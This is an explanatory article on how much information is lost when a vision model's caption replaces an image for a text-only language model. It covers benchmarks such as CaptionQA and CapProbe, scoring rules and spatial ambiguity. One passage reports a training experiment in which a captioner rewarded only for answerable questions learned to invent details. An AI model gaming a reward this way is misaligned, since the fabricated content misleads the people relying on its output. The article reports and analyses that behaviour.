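# What is lost when an image reaches a language model as a caption

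## How captions come to stand in for images

When a language model accepts only text, developers often have a vision model describe a photograph and give the description to the language model. This technique goes back to at least 2018. Many large models now accept images directly, but the technique remains common, mainly because text is easier than images to store, search and inspect. The language model's only information about the photograph is the description.

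### The arrangement

A *captioner* is a vision model that writes a text description of an image, called a *caption*, which can be one sentence or several paragraphs long. Today the captioner is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The caption then goes, along with a question or a task, to a *reader model*, a language model that never receives the image and has to rely on the caption to answer the question or do the task. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well captions replace images, expresses this last step as A = LLM(Q, C), where Q is the question, C the caption and A the answer. The alternative is *direct image access*, where the model that answers also receives the image.

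In practice, a few lines of prompt connect the two models. The template in *Latent-Lens* (2026), a study of small language models, gives the reader model a statement that a vision model looked at the image, the vision model's response in quotation marks, and a request for a short answer based on that response.

Systems differ in whether the captioner is given the question. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, the captioner has only a general prompt to write three to six sentences that would let someone who cannot see the image answer questions about it, mentioning the application or page, the main elements, visible text, numbers and names. Such a *question-blind* caption can only cover what the prompt's author expected people to ask. A *question-aware* caption is written by a captioner that has the question or an instruction derived from it, as the vision model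 in *Latent-Lens* does on question-answering tasks. Question-aware captioning is possible only if the image is still available when the question arrives.

### Why builders use it

Any language model can serve as the reader model, including one available only as a paid service or one too expensive to retrain. When a better language model comes out, the builder can swap it in without changing the captioner.

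Text also takes little space, and ordinary search tools work on it. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, says that translating images into text produces compact, editable records. It also warns that translation can remove information that nobody expected to need when the record was made.

The remaining attraction is that a person can read what passed between the models. Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, call this an "interpretable window" into a system's behaviour, open even to non-experts. That is true of the messages between the models, but reading the caption may not be enough to catch a mistake. The earliest of these systems included a test of whether it is.

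### Early systems

Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018), in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, wanted a vision system whose intermediate step people could examine. Their "semantic bottleneck" is a point where natural language is the only representation of the image. They replaced each photograph with an automatically generated caption and ten questions and answers, and a small trained network (not yet a general-purpose language model) predicted from this text which of 80 kinds of object were in the picture. A comparable system that used image features scored 61.1 in mean average precision, compared with 51.6 for the caption alone and 56.0 for the caption with the questions and answers.

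With human-written captions and answers, the score rose to 72.2, well above the score for image features. For naming objects, at least, much of the shortfall seems to have come from what the 2018 models wrote, and less from the limits of language. Captions probably look better on this task than on any other.

Bucher and colleagues then asked people to find the labels that the text had missed or invented. Across 1,000 images, they caught 308 of the 614 missed labels (50%) and 213 of the 588 invented ones (36%), and roughly 40% of the labels they flagged were false alarms. These people could see both the image and the text. A human reader in a deployed system, who sees the caption and the answer but no image, would probably do worse.

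In 2021 two groups used large pretrained language models to answer questions about images from captions. Both tested on OK-VQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on everyday photographs that require outside knowledge. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, built a system named PICa around GPT-3, a text-only model that was too expensive to retrain for images. One of their examples has the caption "People are standing in a parking lot with some umbrellas as it snows" and a question about the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen. GPT-3 answers "32 degrees", the freezing point in Fahrenheit, which is not in the caption.

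Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (2021) compared captions with image features more directly in *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models*. They trained two models of nearly equal size, both derived from the language model BERT, and gave one the caption and the other numerical features of the image.

| Study | Input about the image | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Salaberria and colleagues, BERT | none | 21.2 |
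| | image features | 29.6 |
| | caption | 32.5 |
| The same study, T5 with 11 billion parameters | caption | 47.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-3 | none | 30.1 |
| | caption | 46.9 |
| | caption and object tags | 48.0 |
| | five human captions | 53.3 |

The model given captions scored about three points higher than the one given image features. That lead shrank to 0.3 points (36.0 against 35.7) after both models had extra training on VQA 2.0, a larger set of questions about what is visible in a picture. With the same kind of captions, scores rose from 29.2 for the smallest T5 model to 47.9 for the largest. Salaberria and colleagues concluded that the stronger inference of text-only language models compensates for the information lost in captioning.

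A better language model makes up for the missing image in the score, on questions that need outside knowledge. On VQA 2.0, the caption-based BERT model scored 59.6 and the image-based one 65.8. The study also had no image-based model with 11 billion parameters to compare with the largest T5, a limitation the paper acknowledges. On OK-VQA the two BERT models nearly tied, but on 38.7% of the test questions exactly one of them was right. One such question was how some meat had been cooked. The caption left this out, while the image showed that the meat was grilled, which a language model could not learn from knowing more about meat in general.

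GPT-3 scored 30.1 with no description of the image, so a fair part of its success did not depend on the image. With one human caption per image it scored 48.7, and with five it scored 53.3, presumably because five people mention things that any one of them leaves out.

The Socratic Models system extended the method to video. It captions key moments from a first-person recording, puts the captions in a timed log, and has a language model answer questions from the log. When asked why the wearer went to the front porch, the model answered that the wearer went to receive a package. Zeng and colleagues note that their captions often missed the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or the spatial relations between objects.

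### Uses in 2025 and 2026

One current use of captions is to let strong text-only models answer questions about images. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning over charts and diagrams, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.1 from the questions alone and 72.7 with the small model's help. GPT-4o, working directly from the images, scored 65.6. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, GPT-4o scored slightly higher, at 68.3 to the pair's 67.4.

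These figures overstate what a single caption can do. The two models exchange messages in a conversation of up to five turns, so DeepSeek-R1 can query the small VLM for more detail. The VLM has the image throughout and produces the final answer. When preparing the small model's training data, Huang and colleagues also discarded questions that no sampled conversation had solved. They attribute most of those failures to visual content too complex or abstract to convey in text. *SeeingEye* (2025) likewise splits the work between a perception agent and a reasoning agent.

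Captions also replace images in the memory of AI agents. An agent that works for hours or days accumulates screenshots and photographs, and many systems keep a description of each instead of the image. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) calls text-centred representation the predominant approach to multimodal memory in language-model agents. The benchmark *MemEye* (2026) finds that MIRIX and SimpleMem, which store images as text, fall behind mainly on fine-grained questions.

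Captions also serve as an index for search. Yang and colleagues, who created the CaptionQA test, list document automation, company-wide retrieval and product recommendation among the uses of such indexes, and report that even strong commercial models lose 9.2 to 16.4 points of accuracy when captions replace images. *RAVEN* (2026), which proposes a robot memory without captions, illustrates the typical failure with a photograph of chicken thighs that a captioner might reduce to "meat in a refrigerator". A later search for chicken thighs can then miss it. This example comes from a competing design and doesn't show how often such failures occur.

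### What it means for a caption to lose something

In an invented example of this loss, a photograph shows a shelf with five jars, one of them open. To the left of the jars is a kettle, and there is also an only partly legible note. The captioner writes, "a shelf with several jars, a kettle and a note".

Everything in that caption is true, but it would be just as true of another photograph with six closed jars, the kettle on the right and a note in clear handwriting. If both photographs receive this caption, the reader model gets identical input for both. Whatever number it gives for the jars is wrong for at least one photograph. If it picks its replies partly at random, each reply has the same probability for both. In the strict sense, a caption has lost a fact when images that differ in that fact receive the same caption. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that when a VLM maps distinct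 visual states to the same internal representation, it cannot label both correctly, and more computation on the text side will not recover the difference.

It is less clear how often real captions coincide. *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting* (2022) observes that captioners favour common words, so many images get similar or even identical captions. But *Communication breakdown* (2022) examined closely neighbouring video frames, for which repeated captions might be expected, and found that the captioner ClipCap produced at least two different captions in 93.7% of cases. Different wording helps only if it bears on the question, because for practical purposes a fact is lost if the caption does not settle it. "Some jars and a kettle" and "several jars, a kettle" are worded differently, but neither gives the number of jars.

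Information theory has a general statement of this, the *data processing inequality*. In words, processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from. Let X be the image, and let I(X; C | Q) be the mutual information between image and caption for a given question, that is, how far knowing the caption reduces uncertainty about the image. If the caption is the reader model's only source of information about the image, then

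I(X; A | Q) ≤ I(X; C | Q).

The answer can contain no more information about the image than the caption did. *MIRL* (2026) applies the same formula to a VLM that first describes an image and then reasons from its description, but only by analogy, since that model still has the image while it reasons. The formula applies literally to a separate reader model, unless that model also gets other information, such as a file name or the surrounding web page.

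A caption also carries little information about its image. Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Makes for Good Image Captions?* that if a captioner always writes the same caption for the same image, the information the caption carries about the image equals the caption's entropy, roughly how unpredictable its wording is. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (2026) uses a small language model to measure that unpredictability and estimates the entropy of a thirty-word caption at about a hundred nats, or some 144 bits. A caption that wasted none of those bits could answer 144 independent yes-or-no questions, but ordinary prose wastes many of them.

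The inequality limits information, not accuracy. Suppose the kettle is on the left in 70% of all photographs with the shelf caption. A reader model that always answers "left" is right 70% of the time, but its answer contains no information about which side the kettle is on in any particular photograph. An answer that the caption does not settle is a *guess*.

A model may still do better with the caption than with the image, because the inequality assumes that all the information present can be used. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which contain a lot of information in Shannon's sense about an opponent's plans but are useless until somebody decrypts them. Decryption adds no information but makes what is there usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features that are easier for a model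 to learn from than raw text. A caption can likewise make the information in an image easier for a model to use. This plausibly explains the three-point lead for captions on OK-VQA, which Salaberria and colleagues attribute to a training set too small to teach BERT to use image features.

### Where a fact goes missing

If the caption doesn't mention the open jar, the error is an *omission*, a fact visible in the image that the caption leaves out. The captioner may have failed to detect that the lid was off, or it may have detected this and left it out. If the captioner instead wrote that all the jars were closed, the error is a *false statement*, a claim in the caption that the image does not show to be true. False statements are more dangerous for a reader model because nothing in the caption indicates that they are wrong.

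Chen and colleagues formalise the difference between an image and its caption by treating each as a list of probabilities over the same atomic pieces of information and subtracting the image's list from the caption's. A negative difference means the caption misses something, which they call undercoverage, and a positive one means it adds something. The result is the same whether a captioner failed to detect an open jar or detected it and did not mention it, because the caption is the same in both cases.

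To separate those cases, one has to question the captioner about the image. In *What Is a Good Caption?*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly 11,000 images and videos for which human annotators had checked facts such as an object's colour, number or position. They sorted each caption by whether it gave the fact correctly, gave it wrongly or left it out. They then asked the same models about those facts while showing them the image or video. They count a case as "know but cannot tell" when a model answers correctly but leaves the fact out of its caption, and they report a significant gap between what models can answer and what they put in captions.

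Calling a fact "unmentioned" may overstate what the model detected when it wrote the caption. The question "is any of the jars open?" directs the model to the lids, which a request for a description does not, so a correct answer shows only that the model can find the fact when asked. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. An undetected fact calls for a better captioner or a sharper image, while an unmentioned one may need only a different prompt. Correcting a false statement requires checking it against the image.

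Models sometimes answer wrongly even when the caption keeps everything the question needs from the image. Salaberria and colleagues describe a photograph of a baseball game whose caption made the sport clear. The question depended on knowing how many strikes make a strikeout. Given the same caption, the BERT model answered incorrectly and the largest T5 model answered correctly.

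## Measuring how much a caption has lost

The usual way to measure the loss is to ask the same questions twice, once about the image and once about the caption. The *caption gap* is the accuracy with the image minus the accuracy with the caption. If a model gets 95% of the questions right from the images, and a reader model gets 80% right from the captions, the gap is 15 percentage points. CaptionQA, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2025, applies this method to photographs, documents, shopping pages and robotics scenes.

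### The procedure

The measurement takes six steps:

1. List the facts that the application needs from its images.
2. Write multiple-choice questions about those facts, with "cannot answer from the caption" as an extra option.
3. Put the questions to a language model that has neither image nor caption, and discard those it gets right more often than chance would explain.
4. Have a VLM answer the remaining questions from the images.
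5. Have the captioner describe each image, and have the reader model answer the same questions from the captions.
6. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

The result depends largely on which facts are chosen. The shelf caption, for instance, loses nothing if the questions cover only which objects are present. Chen and colleagues' theory weights each piece of information in an image by its importance to the task, and their experiments use a set of questions in place of those weights. A measurement that uses questions from a public test therefore depends on what the test's authors considered important.

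The captioner should work under the same conditions as in the application. If it doesn't see the questions in the application, it must not see them in step five either.

Step three depends on the *no-caption baseline*, the reader model's accuracy when it gets the question with neither image nor caption. This baseline can be high, as it was for GPT-3 on OK-VQA and DeepSeek-R1 on MathVista. Questions the reader model can answer without the image or caption make a caption look better than it is, because the model gets them right whatever the caption contains.

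Suppose accuracy is 90% from the images, 75% from the captions and 40% from the questions alone. The gap is 15 points. But the image adds 50 points to what the model could do blind, and the caption adds only 35, so the caption supplies 70% of what the image would have added:

(75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.70.

A builder who has to use a fixed set of questions can't discard the guessable ones, so they should report the baseline next to the gap.

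The gap is also a net figure. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly from the image and the reader model answers 83 correctly from the caption, the gap is 12 points, but the reader model may have missed 14 questions that the first model got right and got 2 right that the first model missed. Counting the two groups separately isolates the 14 losses, which show what the captioner leaves out.

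### The design of CaptionQA

CaptionQA has 657 images and 33,027 questions, about 50 per image. It covers four domains, including embodied AI (AI that acts through a body, such as a robot).

| Domain | Images | Questions | Where the images come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 158 | 10,445 | everyday photographs, including phone albums |
| Document | 178 | 7,422 | screenshots of tax forms, financial reports, lecture materials |
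| E-commerce | 121 | 5,886 | screenshots of product pages |
| Embodied AI | 200 | 9,274 | frames from existing datasets of robots, rooms and first-person video |

For each domain, GPT-5 drafted a list of the kinds of information an application might need, and human experts revised it. The final lists have 25 categories and 69 subcategories. Three models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini) then looked at each image and wrote questions for each subcategory. One of the easiest questions was whether a street sign is present, which the reader model answered correctly from every captioner's caption. One of the hardest was what angle a product photograph was taken from, which the reader model couldn't answer correctly from any captioner's caption.

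Yang and colleagues then applied the text-only filter. They had Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that cannot see images, answer each question ten times with the options in a different order each time, and they discarded the question if the model's accuracy exceeded a threshold slightly above chance. With only ten attempts, a model that guesses at random among four options gets four or more right about 22% of the time, so a filter of this kind probably discards some good questions too.

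After removing near-duplicates, Yang and colleagues showed each image and question to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model could pick an answer or flag the question as ambiguous, unanswerable from the image or unsuitable for testing captions. If both chose the recorded answer, the question entered the benchmark. Human annotators repaired or discarded the rest. The model check cut the number of questions needing human review by more than 90%. In samples of 50 questions per domain, the share of sound questions rose from 86–88% before this stage to 95% for embodied AI, 97% for natural images, 99% for documents and 100% for e-commerce.

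Yang and colleagues compared four candidates for the reader model and chose Qwen2.5-72B, which also did the filtering, for all the main results. Given a blank caption, it replied "cannot answer" 92.61% of the time; ideally it would almost always do so. On a mixed pool of captions from all the captioners, it answered 68.98% of questions correctly, and this varied by only 0.02 points between runs. GPT-5 did slightly better on both tests but was about a hundred times slower.

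The team also estimates that adding a domain of about 150 images and 10,000 questions takes $40 to $60 in model fees, three to four hours on one graphics processor, and about a day of an expert's time. A much smaller set may be enough to choose between captioners, since their ranking on 10% of the images correlated above 0.95 with the full ranking. The size of a gap is harder to estimate than a ranking, because 50 questions about one photograph are not 50 independent tests. If accuracy varies between images with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 40 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, however many questions each image has.

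### The gaps CaptionQA found

Yang and colleagues scored captions from 24 captioners and, for seven of them, published the gap between accuracy from the image and accuracy from the caption. The table gives both accuracies, averaged over the four domains, and the gap in points.

| Captioner | From image | From caption | Natural | Document | E-commerce | Embodied AI | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
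| GPT-5 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 11.30 | 6.72 | 4.96 | 13.81 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7 | 87.0 | 12.02 | 10.11 | 5.03 | 15.78 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0 | 73.6 | 19.39 | 8.47 | 8.80 | 29.06 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 95.7 | 84.7 | 12.09 | 10.06 | 4.87 | 16.96 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 94.8 | 80.7 | 17.12 | 7.79 | 6.62 | 24.86 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 95.3 | 74.6 | 22.41 | 18.49 | 14.51 | 27.49 | 20.7 |
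| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 88.9 | 56.4 | 34.14 | 28.73 | 24.97 | 41.81 | 32.4 |

The caption figures come from the prompt "Describe this image in detail", which Yang and colleagues recommend as the default. The image figures are the caption figures plus the gaps. For GPT-5, this sum agrees with the paper's statement that GPT-5 reaches close to 98% from the image. The paper labels the gap for each domain as a difference in score, a separate measure that gives partial credit. These gaps must be differences in accuracy, because adding GPT-5's gap on natural images to its score on them would give more than 100.

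The three proprietary captioners lose 9.2 to 16.4 points, and the four open ones lose about 11 to 32.4. Of the answers available from the image, GPT-5's captions lose about one in eleven, and LLaVA-OneVision's lose more than one in three. The gap is largest in embodied AI for all seven captioners and smallest in e-commerce for all except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which loses slightly less on documents. Much of the variation between domains comes from the kinds of fact their questions cover, especially spatial relations and fine detail.

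A model's accuracy when it answers from the image is a poor guide to how well it writes captions. The seven models differ by up to 9 points when they answer from the image and by up to 32 when the reader model answers from their captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision differ by about one point in the first test and 17 in the second. The paper's introduction gives this second difference as 32 points, but its fifth section gives 17.2, which the tables support. The 32-point difference is between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision.

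Model size and price do not predict caption quality very well. On the CaptionQA leaderboard, the open 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 86.01, ahead of GPT-4o at 84.56 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 78.94. GPT-5 leads with 90.28.

### The scoring rule

The leaderboard score gives partial credit when the reader model responds that the caption does not settle a question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "cannot answer" earns 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of other options. That is 0.30 with four other options, about 0.38 with three, and 0.55 with two.

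On a four-option question, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average, slightly less than the 0.30 for "cannot answer". An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing scores better only when p is above 0.30. If the caption rules out even one option, a guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time and scores more on average than an honest "cannot answer".

In an invented example, a reader model answers 100 four-option questions from captions. It gets 70 right and 12 wrong, and replies "cannot answer" to 18. Its accuracy is 70%, and its score is

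(70 × 1 + 12 × 0 + 18 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.754, or 75.4%.

If it had guessed blindly on those 18, it would have got 4.5 right on average, which would have raised its accuracy to 74.5% but lowered its score from 75.4 to 74.5.

The rule gives a blank caption a score of about 30 on four-option questions, so the useful part of the scale runs from 30 to 100. LLaVA-OneVision scores 61.45 on documents, and about nine of those points are credit for questions its captions gave too little information to answer. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, a builder can give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot answer", so that guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

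Yes/no questions have no "cannot answer" option, so the reader model has to guess when the caption doesn't contain the answer. They make up 30.4% of the questions on natural images. The published *cannot-answer rates*, the share of questions on which the reader model labels the caption insufficient, evidently leave them out, since Mistral Small's accuracy (15.26%) and cannot-answer rate (96.5%) on natural images add up to more than 100%. Subtracting both figures from 100 therefore doesn't give the share of wrong answers.

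### What distorts the gap

The answerer changes along with the input. When CaptionQA measures accuracy from the image, the captioner itself answers the questions, but accuracy from the caption depends on Qwen2.5-72B. The gap is therefore the sum of two differences:

gap = (captioner's accuracy from the image − captioner's accuracy from its own caption) + (captioner's accuracy from its own caption − reader model's accuracy from that caption).

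The first difference is the loss in the caption. The second is how much better the VLM reads the same text than the language model does, and CaptionQA does not measure it separately. It may be small for GPT-5, which read captions only slightly better than Qwen2.5-72B did. It could be negative for LLaVA-OneVision, because Qwen2.5-72B probably reads text better than a VLM with 7 billion parameters. In that case the published gap understates what the captions lost. A builder can separate the two differences by having the VLM answer from its own caption without the image.

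Yang and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, because people who deploy such systems care whether the captioner and the reader model together reach the right decision. That is a good reason to test with the application's own reader model, but a weaker reason to attribute the whole gap to the caption.

The selection of questions favours two of the captioners when they answer from the image. Most questions entered the benchmark because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had both given the recorded answer from the image, so their scores near 98% partly reflect that selection. On embodied AI, GPT-5 agrees with the recorded answers 98% of the time, although only 95% of the sampled questions there were sound. A sample of 50 is too small to be conclusive, but GPT-5 may be matching some wrong answers in the key. Both effects enlarge the gaps of these two models.

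The text-only filter probably widens every model's gap. It discards the questions that Qwen2.5-72B guesses correctly from the text alone and keeps those it gets wrong, and the same model later answers them from the captions. If kettles are usually on the left, for example, the filter tends to discard questions about kettles on the left and keep those about kettles on the right. Questions from a real application would include more ordinary facts, and the model would guess more of them correctly. CaptionQA is therefore a stricter test of what the caption contains, but a poor predictor of how far a deployed system's accuracy would drop.

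Two of the 24 captioners seem to have failed outright. Over the 16 combinations of domain and prompt, cannot-answer rates range from 82% to 94% for InternVL3-78B and from 85% to 99% for Mistral Small. The reader model's rate with a blank caption was 92.6%, so their captions were about as useful as no caption. Poor vision is an unlikely cause, because on embodied AI the much smaller InternVL3-8B has a rate of 28.4%, against 93.2% for InternVL3-78B. Empty, cut-off or mismatched captions would explain the failures better, so the last two places on the leaderboard are weak evidence of how good these models are. The paper's averages by category appear to omit both captioners, since the lowest score listed for any category of natural images is 42.1, while the two average 38.9 and 35.9 on natural images overall. A builder can catch such failures early by comparing each captioner's cannot-answer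 rate with the rate for blank captions, and by reading a few captions.

### Captioners released in 2026

All 24 entries on CaptionQA's leaderboard date from 19 November 2025, although Yang and colleagues presented the benchmark at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report results for newer captioners in *CapProbe*, published in August. They divided 346 images into regions, about five per image, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro describe each region. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then wrote questions about the regions, and three annotators spent 200 hours checking them. The final set has 25,650 questions, about 74 per image. The reader model is Qwen3-32B, and "cannot be determined" counts as a wrong answer.

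| Captioner | Correct from caption (%) | Cannot-answer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.0 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 63.6 |

When the reader model gave an answer, it was right 93% to 94% of the time for nearly all 13 captioners. The captioners differ mainly in how often their captions contain an answer.

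These figures do not show whether the gap has narrowed since 2025. CapProbe's main results do not include accuracy for answers based on the images themselves, so some of the 31 points that Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions miss may come from questions that are hard even with the image. CapProbe's scores also cannot be compared with CaptionQA's. GPT-4o wrote captions for both tests with almost the same prompt, but the reader model answered 78.8% of questions correctly from its captions of CaptionQA's natural images and only 34.4% on CapProbe.

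The choice of reader model alone can change accuracy by 35 points. Huang and colleagues gave the same Gemini 3.1 Pro captions to three reader models, and accuracy was 43.3% with Qwen3-8B, 68.7% with Qwen3-32B and 78.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute most of the spread to how readily each model declines to answer. A rough calculation supports this. If Qwen3-32B had guessed at random on the 26.3% of questions it declined, it would have gained about 6.6 points, reaching 75.3%, close to Llama's figure. The remaining three points may come from guesses that are better than random, since the steps Huang and colleagues describe for building CapProbe include no text-only filter.

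The three best captioners kept the same order under all three reader models. Comparing captioners using one fixed reader model is therefore fairly safe, but an absolute figure means little unless the reader model is the one the application will use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, may have had an advantage because it helped write the questions. GPT-5.5 also wrote questions and came twelfth of 13, so writing questions does not guarantee a high place. Gemini 3.1 Pro's longer captions may also explain its lead.

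Two other papers use the same method. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) runs CaptionQA and four other question sets, including ones on charts and scanned documents, with one fixed reader model. The *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026) extends the method to video, using GPT-5.6 as the reader model and 8,000 questions with a "not mentioned" answer option.

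### Other measures of a caption

Before question answering became common, researchers usually compared a caption with one or more written by people. Measures such as BLEU and CIDEr count shared words and phrases. They work poorly for long captions because two good descriptions of the same kitchen shelf may share few phrases, while a caption that puts a kettle on the wrong side differs from the correct one by a single word. CLIPScore needs no human caption. It uses a neural network to estimate how well the text matches the image, but its score does not show which fact is missing.

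Scene-graph matching compares facts instead of words. A *scene graph* lists the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them, for example "jar, open" or "kettle, left of, jars". SPICE, an early measure of this type, extracts a scene graph from the caption and compares it with graphs from human captions. CompreCap, a newer benchmark, uses graphs that annotators drew up for 560 images. The comparison shows which objects, attributes and relations the caption missed. According to Huang and colleagues, matching these pieces one by one can lose track of which attribute belongs to which object.

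*CAPEval* (2026) breaks a human-written caption into a checklist of single facts. A language model that does not see the image then marks each fact as correct, wrong or not mentioned in the caption under test. *Coverage* is the share of facts that the caption mentions, and a separate precision score accounts for mistakes. The test has no multiple-choice options, so the language model cannot pick a right answer by luck. However, it cannot detect the loss of a fact that the human-written caption also leaves out.

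All these methods check a list of facts against the caption. A false statement about something not on the list goes unnoticed, so a full assessment also has to work in the other direction. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, define one measure for each. Let B(x) be the set of basic facts in the image and B(y) the set of basic facts asserted in the caption. Then

completeness = |B(x) ∩ B(y)| / |B(x)|

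correctness = |B(x) ∩ B(y)| / |B(y)|.

If an image has ten relevant facts and the caption makes six claims, five of them true, completeness is 5/10 and correctness is 5/6. Nobody can list every fact in an image, so Tang and colleagues estimate completeness using questions that must be answered from the caption, much as CaptionQA does. For correctness, they split the caption into separate claims and have a VLM check each one against the image.

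Their training experiments show why the second check matters. When they rewarded a captioner only for captions that answered more questions, the reward kept rising, but correctness fell markedly in the later stages. They conclude that the captioner had learned to invent details about things the questions did not cover. Anyone who picks or trains a captioner on question answering alone runs the same risk.

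Judges can also compare whole captions. In CapArena, a VLM sees an image with two captions and decides which caption is better, repeating this for 600 pairs. Its rankings agree closely with human preferences, but a preference does not show which fact is missing, and the judge may favour captions in its own style. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, the judge was Qwen3-VL-32B and the two highest-scoring captioners were versions of Qwen3-VL-2B. They may have scored highest because their captions were better or because the judge favoured captions from related models.

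The most indirect method is to turn the caption back into a picture. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026), the image generator Qwen-Image draws a new image from the caption, and a VLM answers questions about it. If the caption kept the relevant facts, the answers should match the original image. The test uses about 7,000 images and 15 kinds of question. But the generator must fill in details the caption omits. Given "several jars", it will draw a specific number, which may happen to be right. It may also misdraw what the caption states clearly. This method, CaptionQA, CLIPScore and a further measure called FLEUR rank several pairs of captioning models differently.

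## Spatial relations and counts

A caption can name every object in a photograph without specifying where the objects are or how many there are of each kind. Spatial relations in everyday photographs have the lowest average score of CaptionQA's 25 question categories. One reason is that the number of relations grows much faster than the number of objects.

### The number of relations in a picture

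A set of n objects forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five objects form 10 pairs, twelve form 66 and thirty form 435. For each pair, someone might ask which object is further left, higher or nearer to the camera, or whether the two touch.

A caption has room for only a few of these facts. *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) counted the separate claims in captions from CapMAS, a five-stage system that writes several captions, checks their claims and rewrites the result. The captions averaged 186 words and 29.3 claims, of which 7.0 failed a check against the image. Even if every claim described a different pair of objects, the caption would state fewer than half of the 66 relations, and no claims would be left for colours, materials or writing.

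Some spatial relations follow from others. If the kettle is to the left of the jar and the jar is to the left of the bowl, the kettle is to the left of the bowl. "Next to", "near" and "beside" do not allow this inference, so a caption that relies on them has to state the relation for each pair of objects.

Suppose a kettle, a jar, a bowl, a cup and a box stand in a row. They have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and a caption that only names them fits all 120. Adding "the kettle is next to the jar" still leaves 48. If the kettle and the jar are treated as a single item, there are four items with 24 possible orders, and the kettle can be on either side of the jar in each.

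| What the caption adds to the five names | Orders still possible |
|---|---|
| nothing | 120 |
| the kettle is to the left of the jar | 60 |
| the kettle is next to the jar | 48 |
| the kettle is immediately to the left of the jar | 24 |
| the kettle is at the left end, next to the jar | 6 |
| from left to right: kettle, jar, bowl, cup, box | 1 |

With 48 equally likely orders left, a reader model has a 50% chance of correctly answering whether the kettle is to the left of the jar. If the model is asked which object is in the middle, its best answer is either the kettle or the jar, each of which is in the middle in 12 of the 48 orders. That answer is right 25% of the time, compared with 20% if the caption had only named the objects.

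Jain and colleagues write the mutual information between image and caption as H(v) − H(v | ŷ), the uncertainty about the image v before reading the caption ŷ minus the uncertainty afterwards. For the row, H(v) is log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, and the 48 orders still possible after reading the caption leave about 5.6 bits of uncertainty. The sentence about the kettle and the jar therefore supplies about 1.3 bits, less than a fifth of the information needed to specify the order.

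The last line of the table gives all of it in nine words. English is adequate for a single row, because the captioner only has to list the objects in order and say that the list is in order. But most scenes also have height and depth, and each direction needs its own list. Twelve objects have about 479 million possible orders in one direction, and an order doesn't give the distances between them. A puzzle grid is much easier to describe, because every cell has a name and text can give the contents cell by cell.

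### Left, near and tilted

Even when a caption mentions a spatial relation, its wording may be ambiguous. If a woman is facing the camera, "a cup to the left of the woman" can mean the left side of the picture or the woman's own left, which is on the right side of the picture. If the captioner uses one meaning and the reader model uses the other, the model's answer about the cup's position will be reversed even though the caption is true. Similarly, "in front of the car" can mean nearer to the camera or near the headlights. Jars and balls cause less ambiguity because they have no front of their own.

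Instructions to captioners can leave open whether "left" means the viewer's left or the subject's. In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) published the prompts they used to caption more than 100 million images for training and testing image generators. In the prompt for long captions, they ask for relationships such as left, right, top and bottom, but do not specify whose left. The sample caption describes two cyclists and a barrier along "the left edge of the road". If this means the viewer's left and the cyclists are riding towards the camera, the barrier is on their right.

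Naming a fixed place removes the ambiguity but gives the captioner more to work out. Human annotators correcting a sample of captions for Chandrasegaran and colleagues found one that put a baseball player near the first-base line, and changed it to the third-base line. First base appears on the right from behind the batter and on the left from the outfield, so the captioner has to know where the camera is to name the correct base.

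Captions also often omit the camera's position. For the robotics and first-person images in CaptionQA, Yang and colleagues report scores of roughly 52% on camera viewpoint and 48% on depth cues, with cannot-answer rates above 30% for both.

The short everyday words for distance are inexact. "Near" may mean five centimetres for two cups and fifty metres for two houses. "Forty centimetres apart" is exact, but a single photograph usually has no scale, so the captioner has to estimate one from objects of familiar size. If the estimate is wrong, the caption states a false distance instead of leaving the distance out.

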